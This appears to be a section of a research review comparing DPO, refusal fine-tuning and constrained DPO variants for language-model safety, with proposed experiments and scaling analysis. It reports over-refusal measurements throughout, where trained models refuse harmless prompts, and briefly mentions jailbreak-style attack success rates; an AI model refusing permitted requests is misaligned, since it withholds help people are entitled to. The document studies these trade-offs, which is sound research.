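The sharpest contrast between DPO and refusal training comes from a Brazilian-Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to make the model safer with DPO, two of them on an earlier version. Refusal training then raised the share of safe answers on 218 harmful prompts from at most about 3 per cent to 97 per cent, though the model also refused 9 per cent of 184 harmless prompts.

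In the most instructive failure, the DPO-trained model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every training pair but refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. A DPO margin has no maximum, and the training margin of 1.0 that Menezes and colleagues call "perfect" corresponds to a gap of only about 10 nats with β = 0.1. The refusals had become about 5,000 times more likely, but a refusal that began with a chance of one in a million would still appear only once in 200 answers.

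Training was also short, at 153 steps, and used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ on an adapter, one-fiftieth of the rate in HARC's plain-DPO baseline. At this margin the gradient weight is still about 0.26, so more training would have continued to move the model. The experiment shows that DPO's training scores can mislead, but it is only weak evidence that well-tuned DPO would have failed.

The same team varied the share of general examples in the refusal-training mix from 10 to 60 per cent, a kind of test that is missing for DPO. With 10 per cent general data, the model refused every harmful test prompt but also 32 per cent of the harmless ones. At 50 per cent, over-refusal fell to 6 per cent and safety fell to 88 per cent. At 60 per cent, over-refusal rose to 12 per cent, but with 34 harmless prompts this is a difference of two answers. The large fall in over-refusal between 10 and 50 per cent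 is more convincing, although each point comes from one training run.

A developer can easily get the mix wrong. In an earlier version, the team added many more refusals without adding general data, so the share of general data fell from about half to 11 per cent, and over-refusal reached 50 per cent. Restoring that share reduced over-refusal to 24 per cent. Adding more helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, such as how to support a friend in crisis, halved it again.

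Models can learn to refuse by reasoning about a request instead of repeating stock phrases. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on step-by-step reasoning about requests and report that these models resisted disguised harmful requests better than models given standard fine-tuning. They then improved robustness further with a version of DPO that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately.

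### Fine-tuning, DPO or both

In some tasks, SFT contributes less than DPO. *Patching LLMs Like Software*, by Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), trains a "patch" of 50 artificial tokens that goes before every prompt, without changing the model's weights. To reduce toxic language, the researchers first used SFT to train the patch to imitate a safer model's text, then used DPO to train it to prefer that model's text to the original model's.

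They compared SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. After SFT alone, the text was fluent but nearly as toxic as before. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent, as measured by how well another language model could predict it. SFT followed by DPO gave low toxicity and reasonable fluency. During SFT, the patched model preferred the safer text in about half of the pairs, no better than chance, and that figure rose only once DPO began. The comparison appears only as a plot, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

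With both stages, Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 13 per cent of prompts, down from 99 per cent. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 98 to 46 per cent, and the text became clearly less fluent.

This looks like the reverse of the Manacá result, but the tasks differ. Most refusals resemble one another, so a model can learn them by imitation. Non-toxic continuations of a sentence have little in common except that they aren't toxic, and SFT never shows the model what to avoid. A patch with 0.003 per cent of the model's parameters may also be too small to learn as much from imitation as full fine-tuning would.

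The patch experiment also complicates the finding about answers from other models. Arif and colleagues paired a safer model's text with the original model's own, much like the worst-performing pairs in *More is Less*, and the patch worked. One difference is that they kept a pair only if the preferred text was acceptable and the rejected text was clearly worse. For harmful requests, the preferred text had to be safe and the rejected text unsafe. This supports the idea that rejecting a model's good answers does more damage than mixing sources, though nobody has tested the filter on the *More is Less* data.

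### A fair head-to-head

None of these experiments compares a constrained DPO variant with plain DPO on a tuned data mix or with a model trained to refuse. The closest are the comparisons Huang, Lin and colleagues ran with MODPO and Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran with SafeDPO, which both used plain DPO on a single fixed mix.

A minimal experiment needs four methods and one base model. SafeDPO is the natural variant to test because it has the strongest published results and reduces to plain DPO when its margin is zero.

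| Method | What it learns from each safe-unsafe pair | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal SFT | the safe answer | share of safety data, learning rate, number of passes |
| Plain DPO | the safe answer over the unsafe one | share of safety data, learning rate, β |
| SafeDPO | the same, with a margin | share of safety data, learning rate, β, Δ |
| Refusal SFT, then plain DPO | the safe answer, then the comparison | share of safety data, both learning rates, β |

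All four would draw on the same safe-unsafe pairs, general pairs and borderline prompts. The unsafe answers should come from the base model, and a classifier should check every flag. SFT would use the preferred answer from each general pair. Because plain DPO and SafeDPO would train on the same pairs, any difference between them must come from the margin or from chance.

Every method also has to get the same tuning budget. In one set of experiments, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried six combinations of hyperparameters for each method, using three learning rates and two values of β for DPO, and three learning rates and two training lengths for SFT. Full grids would favour SafeDPO here because its extra hyperparameter would give it more combinations to try. It would be fairer to try 12 random combinations for every method.

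For each method, the researchers would then pick the most helpful model that met two limits on validation prompts, for example at most 3 per cent unsafe answers and at most 10 per cent over-refusal. Without fixed limits, a method could score best on safety simply by refusing more. If no model from a method met both limits, the researchers would report that as a result.

Each chosen setting would need about five new training runs. In *Tulu 3*, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score varied by only 0.3 points across five seeds, but the 70-billion-parameter model's average score varied by 2.6 points across three. Given the spread Kim and colleagues found for SafeDPO, five runs per method could detect a gap of about 0.3 on their helpfulness scale, where DPO-HELPFUL's full gain is 10.

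The whole experiment would take 48 tuning runs and 20 final ones. SafeDPO took 23 minutes per run in Kim and colleagues' set-up, so 68 such runs would take about 26 hours on the same hardware. Adding general pairs might double this. Even then, the runs would take too little time to explain why the method papers leave these baselines out.

The test prompts should be new to every method, and there should be enough of them to detect the differences of interest. The test needs about 800 risky prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference in unsafe answers when the rates are near 5 per cent. It needs about 560 harmless prompts for the same chance of detecting a five-point difference in over-refusal when the rates are near 10 per cent. XSTest has fewer than half that many harmless prompts, but OR-Bench's hard subset is large enough.

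Two judges of different origin should score safety, with people deciding the cases where the judges disagree. Helpfulness should be measured on ordinary requests, and a test of long answers would catch the kind of damage that SafeDPO suffered in the eight-model retest. Full and partial refusals need separate counts, because papers combine them differently. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for instance, counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots refusals of harmful and harmless prompts side by side for its SFT and DPO models, which makes it easy to see when a model has become safer only by refusing more of everything.

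## Whether the advantage holds in larger models

A constrained variant can work well on a large model and still have lost its advantage there, because plain DPO may have improved with size too. What matters is the gain at each model size $N$:

$$G(N) = H_{\text{variant}}(N) - H_{\text{DPO}}(N),$$

where $H$ is the harmless ratio. Measuring it takes a run of each method at every size. The table lists the sizes at which researchers have tested each method, in billions of parameters (B).

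| Method | Tested beside plain DPO | Tested without plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | 7B | – |
| CAN | 7B | – |
| MODPO | 7B, Llama 3 | – |
| SACPO | 7B | 0.5B, 3B |
| SafeDPO | 7B, 8B, 9B, 12B | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 13B |
| BSO | – | 0.5B, 3B |

The 8B, 9B and 12B comparisons come from Cherednichenko and Klypa's retest of eight models, each from a different family. None of these studies reports the gain over plain DPO at two sizes of the same family. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports good results for MOPO, a constrained method, but only on 1.3B models.

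### SafeDPO from 1.5B to 13B

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO at five model sizes with the same dataset and settings, and scored the answers with the unified reward and cost models.

| Size | Base model | Harmless ratio | Normalised helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 | 96.4% | 4.40 | 6.30 |
| 3B | Qwen2.5 | 95.5% | 4.43 | 6.07 |
| 7B | Llama 2 | 97.2% | 4.86 | 5.92 |
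| 8B | Llama 3 | 97.9% | 4.29 | 6.44 |
| 13B | Llama 2 | 97.0% | 7.60 | 5.57 |

SafeDPO made every model safe, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it scales reliably to 13B. But they report baselines only at 7B, where SafeDPO led DPO-HARMLESS by about 20 points, so their results don't show whether that lead holds at 13B. The lead would be unchanged if DPO-HARMLESS were still about 77 per cent safe at that size, but only two points if DPO-HARMLESS were 95 per cent safe.

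The base model and its fine-tuning also change with size. For the 1.5B, 3B and 13B models, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on Alpaca and then on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. For the 7B and 8B models, they started with existing Alpaca models from PKU-Alignment and fine-tuned them only on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The two Qwen models give the cleanest comparison because they share a model family and a fine-tuning recipe. Their harmless ratios differ by 0.9 points, or about seven answers in 800, and their helpfulness is nearly identical.

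The jump in helpfulness at 13B is harder to interpret, because Kim and colleagues do not say whether they set the scale's two anchors, the starting model and DPO-HELPFUL, separately for each size. If each size has its own anchors, SafeDPO kept three-quarters of DPO-HELPFUL's gain at 13B, compared with less than half at 7B, which would be a real improvement in the trade-off. If every size shares the 7B anchors, the 13B model may score higher mainly because it was more helpful before SafeDPO training.

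### BSO's smaller lead at 3B

Nguyen and colleagues found that BSO's lead over Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO was smaller on a 3B model than on a 0.5B model. They attribute this to the stronger 3B model being better aligned to begin with. They also suggest that the smaller model was more sensitive to how the loss weights safety.

The two models differ in more than size, however. The smaller is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and the larger is Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and each developer had already trained its model to follow instructions in its own way. Tuning could also explain why BSO's lead shrank. Nguyen and colleagues searched for BSO's two main settings on Qwen and list no separate values for Llama. If they reused the Qwen settings, the lead could have shrunk on any other model, regardless of its size. They acknowledge that the best settings can vary between models.

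Separating the effects of model family and size requires at least two sizes from each of two families. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* does this with Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 at 7B and 72B, though it tests plain DPO. The larger models started out safer, as Nguyen and colleagues' explanation requires, but how the models responded to training depended more on family than on size.

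*aiXamine* (2026) reports similar findings. It compares sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, as well as models that share a base but had different post-training. It attributes a model's balance of safety and usefulness mainly to post-training. Models with the same base often differed more than models from different developers. It suggests that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that 0.5B parameters may be too small.

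The better start may therefore be real but have little to do with model size. Repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with fresh tuning would test this and take little compute, since the 3B Llama run took only 45 minutes on one GPU.

### Above 13 billion parameters

There is no known test of a constrained DPO variant on a model above 13B parameters, although an unpublished or obscure one may exist. The closest tests on newer model types all use small models or a different kind of method. For example, Qi and colleagues' MidPO uses a mixture of experts, a model that sends its input to specialised components, but they built it on the 7B Alpaca model.

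Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, raise a further problem, because a safe-or-unsafe flag on the final answer does not cover harmful content in the reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) proposes SaLT-DPO, which scores the reasoning and the answer separately. On an 8B reasoning model, 7.6 per cent of the reasoning was unsafe after SaLT-DPO, compared with 24.8 per cent after a fine-tuning method called SafeKey. The two models complied with 81 and 80 per cent of harmless requests, respectively. The paper reports results for 7B and 8B models. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) tests models of up to 14B and includes plain DPO among its baselines, but its own method uses reinforcement learning.

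Kim and colleagues say that memory limits kept them from testing models larger than 13B. Cost need not stop a larger group from doing so. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting* puts the cost of training a 72B model with plain DPO on 2,000 examples at $20. At that rate, the same number of passes over SafeDPO's 27,000 pairs would cost about $270 with plain DPO. SafeDPO should cost about the same, because it needs no more networks.

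#### What plain DPO does at 70B and above

In the same study, plain DPO cut attack success rates by 10 to 30 per cent. The researchers paired each model's own unsafe answers with safe answers from two other models, then tested the models on topics and attack styles that were not in the training set. Their developers had already aligned all four models with training that included DPO. Even models of about 70B parameters could therefore still be made safer, at least against disguised requests.

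*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how model size affects the data mix. It measures a violation rate, the share of risky prompts that get an answer against Meta's safety policy, and a false refusal rate, Meta's term for over-refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe. The 70B model was also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, which gave it a better balance between the two rates. The evidence is a scatterplot of different data mixes, and the accompanying text gives no exact rates.

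Meta then used DPO with harmful and borderline examples in the preference data. Model size affected the results here too, so Meta chose a different mix of these examples for each size. A comparison that used the same mix at every size could therefore underrate plain DPO at some sizes.

The trade-off between preventing violations and answering harmless prompts remained in larger models. On Meta's internal tests, the 405B model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused harmless prompts more often. Larger models were also not always safer. When asked to run malicious code, the 405B model complied 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for the 70B model.

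### Reasons for the gain to shrink

If a model starts out safer, training has fewer unsafe answers to remove. Suppose the reference model can give only A, the unsafe answer in the running example, or B, the safe one. Suppose also that plain DPO on safety labels shifts the log-odds towards B by 3 nats, and a constrained variant by 5.

| A's share before training | After plain DPO | After the variant | Gain in safe answers |
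|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.1 points |
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.04% | 0.2 points |

The gain in percentage points almost disappears when the starting model is already safer, although the variant still cuts the remaining unsafe answers to about a seventh. A safer starting model could also explain BSO's smaller lead. Researchers should report both measures, because the difference in points shows how many failures a developer avoids and the ratio shows whether the method has become weaker.

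Larger models may also learn more from the same labels. If a model already recognises harmful intent, a few clear examples may be enough to teach it when to refuse, without a stronger training signal from each pair. Meta's finding that the 70B model needed proportionally less safety data supports this. SafeDPO's safety advantage over plain DPO might then shrink. A larger model trained with SafeDPO might also refuse fewer harmless requests that contain alarming words, because it could recognise intent better.

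*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) claims that the benefit of plain DPO narrows "as models scale". It tested three models that take images as well as text, on situations with hidden dangers. DPO made the most capable model, Qwen3-VL, slightly worse, and much of the change in its output was in punctuation. But Qwen3-VL has 4B parameters and the other two models have 7B, so the trend cannot be an effect of size, though it may follow capability or model generation.

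### Reasons for the gain to persist

The data contain conflicting labels regardless of model size. With β = 0.1, the ideal DPO-HELPFUL model multiplies the odds of A against B by 3.3 million. Even a model that initially gave A once in a million answers would give it about 77 per cent of the time after training. A better starting model therefore offers little protection, and a larger model may fit the harmful labels more closely.

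This argument applies only to baselines that learn from the conflicting labels. If plain DPO trains on SafeDPO's swapped pairs, both methods learn to prefer B, so the conflict is no reason to expect a lasting gain from the margin.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compares its method with plain DPO at several model sizes, though the method has no safety constraint. The method keeps the DPO loss, presents the pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference model between stages. Its advantage over plain DPO grew with model size across three sizes of Qwen3, so a gain over plain DPO does not have to shrink as models grow. But the study started from versions of the models without their built-in refusals, which removed the head start that larger models might otherwise have had. It also leaves models above the 8B range to future work.

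### An experiment that would decide

The experiment needs one model family at four or more sizes, with at least one above 13B. At each size, researchers would train SafeDPO, plain DPO on the helpfulness labels, and plain DPO on SafeDPO's swapped pairs. A useful fourth run would be plain DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences, which *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) tests alongside MoCAN and PeCAN.

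Each method would start once from the ordinary instruction-tuned model and once from a version with its refusals removed. This would vary starting safety while keeping size fixed. Every method would also need tuning at every size, or the experiment would repeat the problem with BSO.

The experiment needs more test prompts when the models are safer. If 1 per cent of plain DPO's answers are unsafe, it needs about 4,700 risky prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 0.5 per cent. The PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set is far too small, with about 800 prompts in Kim and colleagues' evaluation.

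Comparing SafeDPO with DPO trained on the swapped pairs would show how the margin's contribution changes with model size. If SafeDPO's lead shrinks with size only in the ordinary models, the likely cause is that larger models start out safer. If it shrinks just as much in models without built-in refusals, it is more likely that larger models recognize harm better. If SafeDPO keeps cutting unsafe answers by the same factor at every size, without increasing over-refusal, the margin remains useful in large models. If SafeDPO keeps its lead over DPO-HELPFUL but never beats plain DPO on the swapped pairs, the lasting gain comes from the labels, and developers can get it without changing the loss.
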